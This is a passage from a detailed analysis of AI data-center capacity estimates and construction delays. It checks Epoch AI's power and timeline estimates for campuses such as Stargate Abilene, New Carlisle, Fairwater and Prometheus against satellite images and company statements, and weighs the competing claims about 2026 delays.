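| Substations | (200 MW + 1,000 MW) ÷ 8 buildings | 150 MW | Mortenson, a construction company |
| Gas plant | 360 MW ÷ 2 buildings | 180 MW | Crusoe's permit documents |
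| Cooling | Capacity of the chillers ÷ cooling overhead × peak PUE | Between 139 and 190 MW | Satellite images |

Crusoe (2025) announced the planned total and the chip count in March of that year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* attributes the 103 MW figure to Crusoe as well. The other inputs are Epoch AI's default peak PUE of 1.4 and the 2.07 kilowatts of IT power per GB200 chip that it used for Colossus 1.

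Crusoe wrote that each building could operate up to 50,000 "NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". Taken literally, that would mean 50,000 racks and over 5 GW per building, so Crusoe must have meant chips. In July, Crusoe (2024) had given a maximum of 100,000 GPUs per building. At 103 MW per building, each GPU would get about 1 kW, less than even the older H100 needs.

The gas plant is the hardest item to convert to a per-building figure. Its 360 MW works out to 180 MW per building if divided between the first two, but 45 MW if divided among all eight. The 180 MW figure makes sense if Crusoe sized the plant to carry the first two buildings with some capacity to spare. Epoch AI's source list supports that reading, since Epoch describes the air permit application there as covering Buildings 1 and 2.

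The cooling estimate comes from the chillers around each building. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* confirms that they are air-cooled.

Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the "most trustworthy and consistent estimate". This is well below the range's midpoint of 165 MW and close to the figures based on Crusoe's statements and on the chips. With 103 MW of IT power, the estimate implies a peak PUE of 1.43. Crusoe gives an annual average design PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 for the first two buildings, and the peak should be somewhat higher in a Texas summer. Eight buildings at 147 MW would need 1,176 MW, which rounds to Crusoe's 1.2 GW.

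SynMax's *Vulcan Weekly Research* gives a lower figure, 120 MW per building. It also gives 1.2 GW for the campus, although eight buildings of 120 MW would total only 960 MW. If the 120 MW is facility power, it would imply a peak PUE below 1.2, which is unlikely for an air-cooled site in Texas.

### How much depends on Crusoe

Four of the six figures in the table are based on Crusoe's own statements. The permit documents deserve more weight than a press release, because misleading a regulator is riskier, but they still record what the company planned. Images show the substations, and another company described them, but their ratings probably also reflect Crusoe's plans, since a developer orders a grid connection to suit the load it expects.

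Only the cooling estimate starts from equipment that Epoch AI counted itself, and it may not be fully independent, because Epoch AI may have used Abilene to tune its cooling model. The estimate could also be off by up to a factor of 1.4, so if the true value were 147 MW, the estimate could be anywhere from 105 to 206 MW.

The agreement is therefore good evidence that Crusoe was installing equipment on the scale it had announced. A campus with half the promised capacity would probably have had visibly too few chillers. But counting chillers could not confirm that each building would hold 50,000 chips, or that its IT power was 103 MW rather than 90 MW.

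Oracle later provided a better check on both numbers. On September 10, 2026, its co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer, "representing 618 megawatts and 75% of total capacity", according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. That averages 103 MW per building.

Magouyrk also said that Oracle delivered 131,000 GPUs in Abilene in the quarter from June through August. The campus was at 42 percent of its total capacity at the start of that quarter, according to Oracle's *From the Q4 earnings call*. If 131,000 GPUs raised the share from 42 to 75 percent, the full campus will have about 397,000, or just under 50,000 per building. The dates don't match exactly and the percentages are rounded, but the result is very close to what Crusoe had announced 18 months earlier.

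The same figures give 2.08 kilowatts per chip, almost identical to the 2.07 that Epoch AI uses for IT power. If Oracle's megawatts included cooling, the result should be about 2.9. The match supports Epoch AI's method of converting chips to power, though Oracle's 618 MW is probably a design value based on similar specifications. The comparison leaves out cooling, so it does not test the 147 MW figure.

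### The build-out in images

Workers began clearing land for the first two buildings by the end of May 2024. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* dates the shell of the first building to December 2024, and by June 28, 2025, its chillers were in place. Epoch AI now gives these dates for full operation:

| Buildings | Start of full operation | IT power on the campus | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | Image, and three months since the first chips arrived |
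| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | A month after Oracle reported 200 MW |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | Comparison with the progress of Building 3 |

Satellite images show when the outside of a building is finished, but they don't show the chips being installed inside afterward. Epoch AI's previous date estimates relied more on the exterior, and several were too early.

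When Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025, it captioned the September 26 image as showing Buildings 1 and 2 "likely fully operational". It later moved Building 2's date to December because trucks and construction equipment still stood beside it, while Building 1 had rows of parked cars. A September fact sheet from Oracle (2025) supports the change, since it describes only one building as running. Crusoe (2025) was less clear, announcing on September 30 that the first phase, which consists of both buildings, was "up and running".

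In late 2025, SynMax flew a thermal drone over the campus and found every cooling unit at both buildings warm. It called this "definitive evidence" of live AI workloads and concluded that both buildings were fully operational. The heat shows that equipment inside was running, but testing a new building also generates heat. Without calibration, the images can't show whether a building is full or half full. SynMax repeated a claim by Industrial Information Resources, a market research company, that both buildings had come online on July 31, but Oracle's fact sheet makes that unlikely for the second building.

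State records helped date Building 2. A filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for the building's four data halls and an office. That date was consistent with an image from January 15, 2026, in which Building 2 looked as finished as Building 1. The record for Building 4 was less reliable. The completion date it gave had passed by March 24, 2026, but Oracle's later figures suggest that the building was still not fully in service in early June.

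Epoch AI's largest error came that spring. On April 17, its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were operating, with 0.6 GW of facility power, and that the campus would reach 1.2 GW in the third quarter. Five days later, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene. That is the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW of facility power, so the estimate was twice the actual figure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a correction the same day, which moved the 0.6 GW milestone to late May and the last two buildings from July to November.

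In the March 24 image, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the first two buildings. Epoch AI now takes this as a sign that Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet in full use.

The revised date was much closer, though still a little early. Oracle's 42 percent in June corresponds to 346 MW of IT power, or about three and a third buildings. Epoch AI's timeline counted four buildings by then, with 412 MW, which was 19 percent too high. Epoch AI did not count the next two buildings in July, when they had roofs but work inside continued. It waited to add them until after Oracle's September earnings call.

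### The campus in late 2026

The developers were too optimistic as well. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to finish all eight buildings in mid-2026, and Oracle's fact sheet still gave that date in September. By March 2026, Crusoe had moved completion to the end of the year (Crusoe, 2026). Epoch AI forecast in November 2025 that Abilene would reach 1 GW in July 2026, which was also too early.

Oracle did better over a shorter period. The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year* reported that in June 2026 Oracle promised to deliver a further 35 percent of the campus within three months. That would have brought the total delivered to 77 percent, and it reached 75 percent.

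The campus therefore had 618 MW of IT power and about 300,000 chips on September 10. At 147 MW per building, its facility power was about 880 MW. Epoch AI has counted all eight buildings as operational since November 1, with 824 MW of IT power and computing capacity of 1,019,000 H100-equivalents.

The last quarter of that capacity is a projection. Epoch AI's latest high-resolution image is from July 27, when the final two buildings were not yet finished inside. Its researchers noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had in September 2025, and assumed it would take the same seven months to open. The seven-month figure is based on an April opening for Building 3, but their timeline now has it opening in late May. By the same reasoning, Building 8 would then open in late November.

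Oracle's schedule is consistent with late November but doesn't guarantee it. In Moomoo's machine-generated transcript, *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, Magouyrk says Oracle will deliver the remaining capacity in "the subsequent quarter", which ended on November 30. Oracle's written version of his remarks has "quarters", which allows more time. All eight buildings may therefore have been running by early December, but Oracle's figures confirm only six.

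Future images of the area will be harder to interpret. OpenAI dropped a plan to expand the site to 2.1 GW, and Crusoe is now building a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on adjoining land. Each of the two Microsoft buildings will have 336 MW of IT power, more than three times as much as each OpenAI building. Anyone who counts all the buildings and multiplies by 147 MW will get the wrong total, and may attribute Microsoft's computers to OpenAI.

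### Chips in use and power from gas

Oracle's figures show how many chips it has delivered, but not how many are in use. Epoch AI assumes that "delivered" means installed and ready. Oracle reported company-wide GPU utilization of 97.9 percent for the summer quarter. Magouyrk discussed that figure together with contract renewals and resales, so it probably measures the share of chips that customers are renting, not how heavily the chips are used. He also said that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was trained in Abilene, which implies heavy use for some period but doesn't show how many chips were used.

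The gas plant's contribution is even less certain. Its ten turbines have a total nameplate capacity of about 360 MW, and Crusoe finished installing them in January 2026, according to Cleanview. Crusoe wrote in its impact report for 2024 that the plant would help the campus start sooner and later provide backup power. Its March 2025 announcement mentioned a 1.2 GW grid connection and described the gas plant only as backup. Epoch AI expected Abilene to run on gas at first and then connect to the grid.

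The images suggest that grid power was important from the beginning. On September 26, 2025, only five turbines were in place, but the campus already had a substation that Epoch AI lists at 200 MW, enough for Building 1 at full load. Building 2 raised peak demand to about 294 MW. Epoch AI considers the substation sufficient for both buildings, which would be true only if its 2024 expansion had raised its capacity well above 200 MW. Otherwise, the turbines had to supply up to 94 MW, which would take about three of them.

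In late 2025, SynMax saw exhaust from only one of the ten turbines. That is weak evidence that the other nine were off, because turbine exhaust is often invisible in ordinary pictures and the drone recorded only one moment. If only one turbine was running, it could have supplied no more than about 36 MW.

*Bypassing the Grid*, Thomas's analysis for Cleanview, counts all 360 MW of the plant's capacity as operating in mid-2026, apparently because construction was complete. Global Energy Monitor's *Longhorn Data Center power station* also lists the plant as operating, but notes that some units are not. By late July 2026 the 1 GW substation looked complete, so the grid could probably supply the whole campus, with the turbines as backup. The plant's fuel use or repeated thermal images of its exhausts would show whether Crusoe has made that switch.

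## Amazon, Microsoft and Meta campuses and the forecasts of November 2025

Crusoe and Oracle published enough about Abilene for outsiders to check most of their own estimates. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have published much less about their largest campuses, which are also harder to measure from above. When Epoch AI opened its database on November 4, 2025, it still forecast the month in which one campus from each of these three companies, as well as Colossus 2 and Abilene, would reach 1 GW of facility power. All five forecast months have now passed.

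### Amazon's buildings without fans

Amazon is building a campus near New Carlisle, Indiana, for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The campus is part of Project Rainier, a group of data centers that run on Amazon's own Trainium chips. Most of the buildings cool their servers directly with air and have no chillers or cooling towers outside, so Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't apply to them.

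Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* bases most of its dates on roofs and backup generators. The researchers counted Buildings 1 to 7 as operational on June 23, 2025, because their roofs had been complete for more than five months. They counted Buildings 8 to 11 as operational on December 23, when the generators and roof chimneys looked finished. They estimated March 23, 2026 for Buildings 12 to 16, based on how long earlier buildings had taken to open from a similar state.

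Roofs and chimneys don't show how many megawatts a building can use. The best evidence came from the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, who said in October 2025 that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers this consistent with its estimate for the first seven buildings, which is 398 MW of IT power and 300,000 H100-equivalents. A Trainium2 performs about 1.3 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, roughly two thirds as many as an H100, so the estimate corresponds to about 457,000 chips at 0.87 kW each. At that power per chip, 500,000 chips would need about 435 MW of IT power, 9 percent more than the estimate. The agreement isn't a test of Epoch AI's database, because the executive spoke before the database opened.

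Epoch AI assigns about 57 MW to each of the first 16 buildings. If that figure is wrong, the estimate for the whole campus is wrong by the same proportion. For Buildings 19 to 32, which Amazon has not yet built, Epoch AI used an air permit filed in May 2026. It expects the finished campus to have 1,925 MW of IT power. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) gives 2.2 GW for the finished site. The two figures agree if the ratio of facility power to IT power (PUE) is 1.14, which is the value listed for the first building in *Amazon*, an entry in Baxtel's data center directory. This agreement suggests that Epoch AI has understood Amazon's plans, but it doesn't show how much of the campus is running.

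Amazon's description of its progress can mislead. According to DataCenterNews, the campus became "fully operational" in October 2025, when Epoch AI counted seven of 32 buildings. The same article reports that seven buildings were running within seven months of the start of construction in September 2024, or by April 2025. That is two months before Epoch AI's date, so the roof rule may have dated those buildings too late.

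The rule gave too early a date for Buildings 17 and 18. In a ranking from around June 2026, Epoch AI expected both to open on June 21. But an image from June 3 showed unfinished generators and cooling units beside them, and the researchers moved the date to October 19. The visible cooling units differ from Amazon's standard design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as companies pack more computing power into each building. Epoch AI's cooling model may therefore work better on Amazon's newer buildings.

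### The misread condensers in Wisconsin

The many fans visible at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, belong to air-cooled condensers. Epoch AI mistook these for cooling towers when its model estimated 1.5 GW for a single building.

A cooling tower removes heat by evaporating water. Evaporating one kilogram of water removes about as much heat as warming 240 kilograms of air by 10 degrees Celsius, so a tower can remove a lot of heat for its size. An air-cooled condenser keeps the liquid inside tubes and blows air across them. Because nothing evaporates, a fan of the same width removes much less heat. From above, both look like rows of large fans.

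Microsoft described the Wisconsin site's cooling system when it announced the site in September 2025. Tom's Hardware (2025) reported that hot water flows in a closed loop to fins outside the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, cool it. Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, calls the fins dry coolers, a more exact term because the water in them never turns to vapor.

Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives the building 369 MW of IT power, or about 2.1 MW for each of the 172 fans. The original figure of 1.5 GW was about four times as high, while Epoch AI allows for an error of a factor of 1.4 in most of its estimates.

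The researchers noticed the problem because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size, and they learned later what the equipment was. They might have missed a smaller error. MISO, the regional grid operator, was planning for 1,480 MW of Microsoft demand in Mount Pleasant in 2026, which could even have seemed to confirm the mistake, although that figure covered the company's whole load there, not one building. Water records would have been a better check, because cooling towers removing 1.5 GW of heat would evaporate up to 14 million gallons a day, while a closed loop needs very little new water once it is full.

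Epoch AI's published estimates for the site were also high. *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected 3.3 GW for four buildings by late 2027, an average of 825 MW of facility power per building, but described this projection as more speculative than Epoch AI's other estimates. The current estimate for the first building is 443 MW at a peak PUE of 1.2, just over half that average. Lockwood identifies the site with a 450 MW project that Microsoft was already building in Mount Pleasant, which supports the lower figure. Epoch AI no longer lists its cooling model among the sources for the Wisconsin timeline. Microsoft has since replaced the later buildings with a new design, so the 3.3 GW projection can't be tested.

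The forecast of the opening date was much better. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first phase in March 2026, and Microsoft announced on X that Fairwater had become operational on April 16. Data Center Map's *Microsoft Fairwater 1 Campus* gives June instead, but Microsoft's statement is the better source. The outside of the building had looked complete in an image from January 28, but Epoch AI waited to count it as operational because Microsoft's announcements indicated that it was not yet fully so.

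### Microsoft's campus in Fayetteville

Microsoft's second Fairwater site is in Fayetteville, Georgia, near Atlanta. The data center developer QTS built it, and Microsoft is the tenant. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Microsoft did not comment on its annual electricity use when it announced the site. Epoch AI forecast that the campus would reach 1 GW in March 2026, but called this "borderline".

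Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta campus has not reached a gigawatt and may never reach it. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* puts its IT power at 321 MW until June 14, 2026, when the last two of its four buildings opened, and 636 MW since then. That means 763 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 890 MW at 1.4. The campus would need a PUE of almost 1.6 to reach 1 GW. Two more buildings are under construction, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will rent them and leaves them out of the projection.

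The last buildings opened about three months after the forecast date, but the more important mistake was overestimating the campus's size. The forecast of a gigawatt was between 12 and 31 percent above the current estimate. Errors of that size are normal for Epoch AI's method, but this one led to the forecast of a milestone that the campus has not reached.

### Meta's tents in Ohio

Prometheus, Meta's AI cluster in New Albany, Ohio, combines the company's own buildings with leased ones, ITPro reported, citing SemiAnalysis. The buildings are spread through a business park where Google, Amazon and Microsoft also have data center sites. Google's campus is just across Beech Road, according to Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster*. An analyst has to work out which buildings belong to Prometheus before estimating its capacity.

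Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* lists 27 buildings, some of them unfinished. They include 18 weatherproof tents, ordinary data center halls, and buildings that belong to the developers QTS and Vantage. Images can show the cooling equipment on a leased building but not the tenant's name, so the researchers also use land use maps and regulatory filings. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they are close together, usually within 10 kilometers, and share a hardware owner or operator. The size of Prometheus therefore depends partly on where the researchers draw its boundary.

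The tents caused a different problem, because Meta finished them while other crews were still building the adjacent gas plants they depend on for power. Around June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Prometheus had reached 760,000 H100-equivalents on May 28, which would have made it the largest AI data center in the world. The current timeline gives only 419,000 for that date.

Epoch AI's power estimates for Prometheus may have been too high even earlier. Around the start of 2026, 404 Media found a figure of 691 MW, probably for facility power, in the database. The current timeline gives 368 MW of IT power for January 18, equivalent to 442 to 515 MW of facility power. If the current timeline is right, the earlier figure was 34 to 56 percent too high.

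Thermal images later helped Epoch AI distinguish tents that were operating from those that were only finished. On August 31, 2026, RAAD, a company that supplies drone images, filmed the six southern tents and the gas plant that feeds them. The roof vents were hot on four of the six tents (67 percent) and cold on the other two. At the plant, turbines with a combined nameplate capacity of 138.8 MW out of 200 MW (69 percent) were running. Epoch AI concluded from these figures that about two thirds of this part of the site was working.

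The close match between the percentages is limited evidence, because thermal images don't show how hard the turbines or the computers were working. The cold vents are stronger evidence, because a tent full of working chips would have to release heat somewhere. At the northern plant, RAAD's video from August 19 showed no turbines running, although the 12 tents there looked finished. Counting those tents as operational, at about 26 MW each, would have added about 310 MW of IT power that Meta could not yet use.

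The database has listed Prometheus at 676 MW of IT power since November 30, up from 471 MW at the end of August. But this increase is a projection that Epoch AI made by early October, based on documents about when the gas plants would be ready. The last drone images it cites, from September 8, show the northern turbines in place but not running. Measured AI reports more than 500 MW of AI computing installed at Prometheus and Meta's New Albany campus together. That is compatible with Epoch AI's lower figure for August, because chips can be installed before there is power to run them.

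### How the five forecasts turned out

The table compares Epoch AI's forecasts with the dates the evidence now supports. Where Epoch AI's current timelines give only IT power, the dates assume a peak PUE of 1.2 for New Carlisle and 1.4 for Colossus 2. For Prometheus, either ratio is plausible because Meta owns some buildings and leases others.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Date now believed | Slip | Confirmed by a company or utility? |
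|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 months | No |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 months | Partly: SpaceX's totals imply over 1 GW of installed chips by June 30, though some may not have been running |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | Not reached; now 763 to 890 MW | No date projected | No |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 (projected) | 8 to 14 months | No |
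| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 (estimated) | 4 months | Partly: Oracle had delivered six of eight buildings, or about 880 MW, by September 10 |

None of the five sites reached a gigawatt in the month forecast, and every forecast was too early. Epoch AI expected all five to have passed the threshold by the end of July 2026, but probably only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had done so. If the forecasts had been equally likely to be early or late, the chance of all five missing on the same side would have been one in sixteen, so they were probably biased toward early dates. Part of the bias may come from Epoch AI's notes on construction timelines, which define each milestone as "the earliest point" at which a site is expected to have reached the threshold. Such a date shows how soon a company could have a gigawatt, but it will usually be too early as a prediction.

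Abilene and New Carlisle were delayed because their equipment and interiors took longer to finish than expected. Prometheus also had to wait for its gas plants, and the current estimates for the site are lower than those Epoch AI published in early and mid-2026. Fayetteville had less capacity than Epoch AI had thought.

The two-month slip at New Carlisle, apparently the best result, is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 910 MW of IT power on March 23, or 1,092 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2. If the true IT power was 9 percent lower, the campus was just short of a gigawatt on that date and passed it only when Buildings 17 and 18 opened. Epoch AI estimates that they opened in October, which would make the slip nine months. The slip is the gap between an older Epoch AI estimate and a newer one, and neither date comes from Amazon.

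Some other forecasts from November 2025 did better. Epoch AI predicted that Colossus 2 would be the most powerful AI data center of 2026, with 1.4 million H100-equivalents. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed it first in the world with 1,475,000. The forecast was nearly right about the largest site's capacity at the end of the year, though Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to grow sooner.

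### Which campus was the largest

In early 2026, two of the best-known trackers seemed to disagree about New Carlisle because Epoch AI was forecasting when each campus would pass a threshold, while SemiAnalysis was ranking sites by their current size. As Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* pointed out, Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to be the first campus to reach a gigawatt, and SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth among the largest AI data centers.

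SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also drew the boundaries of a data center differently. SemiAnalysis combined campuses that are linked by fast networks and can train a model together. Google's clusters around Columbus, Ohio, and Omaha, Nebraska, took the top two places in its ranking. It put the Columbus cluster at more than 1 GW, of which only about 500 MW was for AI and the rest for Google's other computing. Epoch AI lists the sites in each cluster separately and tries to count only AI chips.

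Epoch AI's own figures show how much the grouping matters. In its ranking from around June 2026, New Carlisle had 471,000 H100-equivalents in February, and the Google sites in Columbus, New Albany and Lancaster, Ohio, had about 437,000 combined. New Carlisle was more than twice as large as any one of the three, but only 8 percent larger than all of them together.

The trackers may also have counted different numbers of working buildings in Indiana. Neowin's *These are the biggest AI data centers owned by Big Tech*, a list that draws on SemiAnalysis, gives New Carlisle 420 to 500 MW in operation. Epoch AI estimates that the first seven buildings have about 478 MW of facility power, so Neowin's figure probably covers those seven. But by late December, Epoch AI counted 11 buildings, with 626 MW of IT power. At that size, New Carlisle would have had more power for AI than Google's Columbus cluster,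 though not more total power.

Data Center Richness wrongly described Epoch AI's milestone as a gigawatt of IT power, when the forecasts were for facility power. New Carlisle did not reach 1 GW of IT power until October 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate. In early November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it first, with 1,037 MW against 946 MW for Colossus 2. By the end of the month, Epoch AI had raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which moved New Carlisle to second place.

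Statements by Amazon and Anthropic don't settle whether New Carlisle was the first to reach a gigawatt. The AWS chief executive's figure of about 500,000 chips supports an estimate of roughly 400 MW of IT power in October 2025, well before the campus could have reached a gigawatt. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Claude was running on a million Trainium2 chips later that month. Those chips were in Project Rainier data centers in three states, and the total doesn't show how many were in Indiana. Amazon's figure of 2.2 GW is for the finished campus.

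Cleanview's *Amazon's Power Playbook* (2026) credits Amazon with building the world's largest data center, but Cleanview is another outside tracker. A record of the New Carlisle campus's peak demand in spring 2026 from its utility, Indiana Michigan Power, would be better evidence. A peak above 1,000 MW would confirm that the campus had passed the threshold. A lower peak would be harder to interpret, because data centers rarely use all the power they can draw.

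## Whether data centers are late, judged from satellite images

All of Epoch AI's November 2025 forecasts were too early, and so are many of the opening dates companies announce. Satellite images are a good way to check these dates, because a site that is still bare ground in April will not be running computers in June. Investigators can also use the images to check a company's claims about its progress.

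### The steel structures in Ajman

In October 2024, Khazna Data Centers, the largest data center builder in the Middle East and North Africa, announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and said that work had already begun. The Federation of American Scientists confirmed this with a free Sentinel-2 image taken the day before the announcement, which shows the outline of the site and a line of freshly disturbed earth.

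On April 21, 2025, Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the site. The Federation concluded that the claim was inaccurate. The April 3 image can't disprove the claim alone, because it was taken 18 days before the announcement, but later images support the Federation's conclusion. In images from May 28 and June 10, workers seem to be covering the base of the building with concrete slabs. The metal frame was not nearly complete until around August 22, and the eastern end still had exposed foundations then.

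The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", perhaps parts that had not yet reached the site. The announcement could have been true if, for example, a factory had finished making the steel by April. The images rule out only the ordinary meaning, that the building's frame was standing.

Khazna's opening date is easier to check. In October 2024 the company said the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although such projects typically take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. By April 2025, when it announced that the steel was complete, the company was giving a date of December 2026 for an "initial project phase", more than a year later than it had said in October.

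### Forty percent late, or half

The Financial Times reported on April 16, 2026 that almost 40 percent of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule, according to PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines*. The figure came from SynMax, the firm that flew a thermal drone over Abilene. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* explained that it referred to projects due in 2026 that SynMax expected to finish more than three months late.

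SynMax uses satellite images to find when workers cleared the land for a data center and put up the first structure. To estimate when the data center will be finished, it adds the time earlier projects took to get from those stages to completion. The fastest, average and slowest earlier projects give the earliest, median and latest completion dates, which SynMax compares with the date the developer announced.

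The examples in SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* suggest that the formula for predicting completion dates is very simple. For three buildings whose first structures appeared between November 2025 and March 2026, the median completion date is exactly 413 days after the first structure. For a fourth, where workers had only cleared the land, it is 639 days after the clearing began. The median doesn't seem to depend on a building's size or on who is building it. SynMax expected one of the three buildings to be almost ten months late and another to be more than seven months early.

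For some projects, the exact formula for judging lateness makes little difference. One project's fourth building, for example, was due on June 30, 2026, but had no walls on April 23.

The Financial Times' main examples were two Texas campuses for OpenAI. In Shackelford County, Vantage Data Centers is building ten data centers for Oracle, which will supply the chips. In early April, SynMax saw six cleared plots there but construction on only one. In Milam County, where SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy is building a 1.2 GW campus, SynMax saw one building under construction.

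All three companies that responded denied any delay. OpenAI said its program was "on schedule", and Oracle said each data center it was developing for OpenAI was progressing on time. SB Energy said Milam would be one of the fastest data centers of its kind. Tom's Hardware quotes no completion dates from them, so the statements are hard to check. But construction executives reported shortages of electricians and pipe fitters at the sites.

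In February 2026, Sightline Climate, a data firm, had reported that as many as half of the data center projects due worldwide that year could face delays. Up to 11 GW of the year's capacity showed no signs of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Since a data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, a project that had not started by February was very unlikely to open that year.

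On April 1, Bloomberg cited Sightline's figures for the United States alone. Only about 5 GW of the roughly 12 GW expected in 2026 was under construction. Other news outlets turned this into headlines that half of American data centers were being delayed or canceled.

### The choice of denominator

SemiAnalysis replied in June with *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), which argues that Sightline's list leaves out many real projects and includes many that were never going to open in 2026.

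Several announced projects appear unrealistic. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus named Data City, with the first 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no work there. APR Energy was still looking for a customer in June 2025 when it announced a Texas campus of up to 400 MW, with the first phase due to open in early 2026. Cloudburst, a developer in San Marcos, Texas, plans a 1.2 GW campus but promised only 50 MW of it for 2026. Some public estimates count the full 1.2 GW as due that year, which makes the delayed capacity 24 times too large.

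The four estimates measure different things:

| Estimate | What it covers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax, April 2026 | US projects due in 2026 | Projects expected to be over three months late | Almost 40% |
| Sightline, February 2026 | Projects due worldwide in 2026 | Projects that could face delays | Up to 50% |
| Sightline, reported by Bloomberg in April 2026 | About 12 GW due in the US in 2026 | Capacity not under construction | About 58% |
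| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | Its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 | Change in the forecast over six months | About 1% for the big cloud companies' own buildings, under 5% for leased ones |

In the Bloomberg version, construction had not started on 7 GW of the 12 GW, or 58 percent. That share depends on which projects Sightline counted, and it can change without any building opening earlier or later. It would fall to 35 percent if Sightline had missed another 8 GW that was due in 2026 and under construction. If the 7 GW consisted entirely of projects like Data City, and Sightline had left them out, the share would be zero.

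SemiAnalysis finds that the two largest cloud companies alone have more than 5 GW under construction, which is some evidence that Sightline's list is incomplete. But SemiAnalysis doesn't say how much of that capacity is due in 2026, so the figure may include buildings that were always meant to open later.

The small change in SemiAnalysis's forecast doesn't show that developers meet their announced dates. SemiAnalysis puts most speculative projects in 2028 or later, so its forecast for 2026 doesn't change when one of those projects misses a 2026 date. A stable forecast can also be wrong. Knuhtsen and colleagues cite their prediction that CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026. That matched the company's guidance, but as of June 2026 the result was still unknown.

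SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* contains the best evidence on the dispute. In September 2025, SynMax's database listed 168 projects, with 11 GW of capacity, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only half of that capacity, 5.5 GW, arrived on time. Yet about 10 GW came online in the whole market, only about 9 percent below the forecast, because projects missing from the September list added 5.3 GW. The apparent delay therefore depends on whether one tracks the listed projects or the market total.

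SynMax's figures therefore support part of each side's case. Developers' dates were unreliable, as SynMax and Sightline had warned, but the total build-out was close to the expected size. The missing 5.3 GW also supports SemiAnalysis's complaint about incomplete lists, because given normal construction times, most of those projects were probably already under construction in September 2025.

Both firms have a commercial interest in the dispute. SynMax sells its tracking data under the name Vulcan and used the Financial Times story to advertise it. SynMax's *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* (2026) is aimed at investors and suppliers, who have more reason to buy the data if delays are common. SemiAnalysis sells a competing model, and in its article it attacks cheaper ones made with AI coding tools as "vibe-coded". SemiAnalysis also shows one of its predicted delays only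 to paying subscribers. Neither firm has published a full list of projects with predicted and actual dates, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

### SynMax's check of its own forecasts

SynMax measured its accuracy on the same 168 projects. It sorted them by comparing its own estimates from September 8, 2025, with the expected dates from IIR Energy, part of Industrial Information Resources, and then checked which had opened on time.

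SynMax's headline success rate is 99 percent, for projects whose reported date was earlier than its earliest estimate. SynMax also reports 79 percent for dates between its earliest and median estimates, and 69 percent for dates earlier than the median. In each group, SynMax's estimate implied that the project would be late, so the success rate is the share of projects that were late.

| Reported opening date | Projects | Capacity | Late, by number of projects | Late, by capacity |
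|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before SynMax's earliest estimate | 12 | 2.2 GW | 92% | 99% |
| Between its earliest and median estimates | 39 | 3.3 GW | 79% | 79% |
| Before its median estimate | 100 | 7.5 GW | 66% | 69% |
| All projects | 168 | 11 GW | Not given | 50% |

Half of the capacity was late, so always predicting "late" would have been right for 50 percent of it without any satellite images. Compared with that baseline, 69 percent is a modest improvement and 79 percent is a larger one.

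The 99 percent success rate is measured by capacity and covers only 12 projects, which make up a fifth of the capacity. Eleven of the 12 were late, and the exception was a small project of 30 MW, so the rate by number of projects is 92 percent. With so few cases, the true rate by project could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 percent to nearly 100 percent. These projects were also the easiest to predict, since to finish on time their developers would have had to build faster than on any project in SynMax's records.

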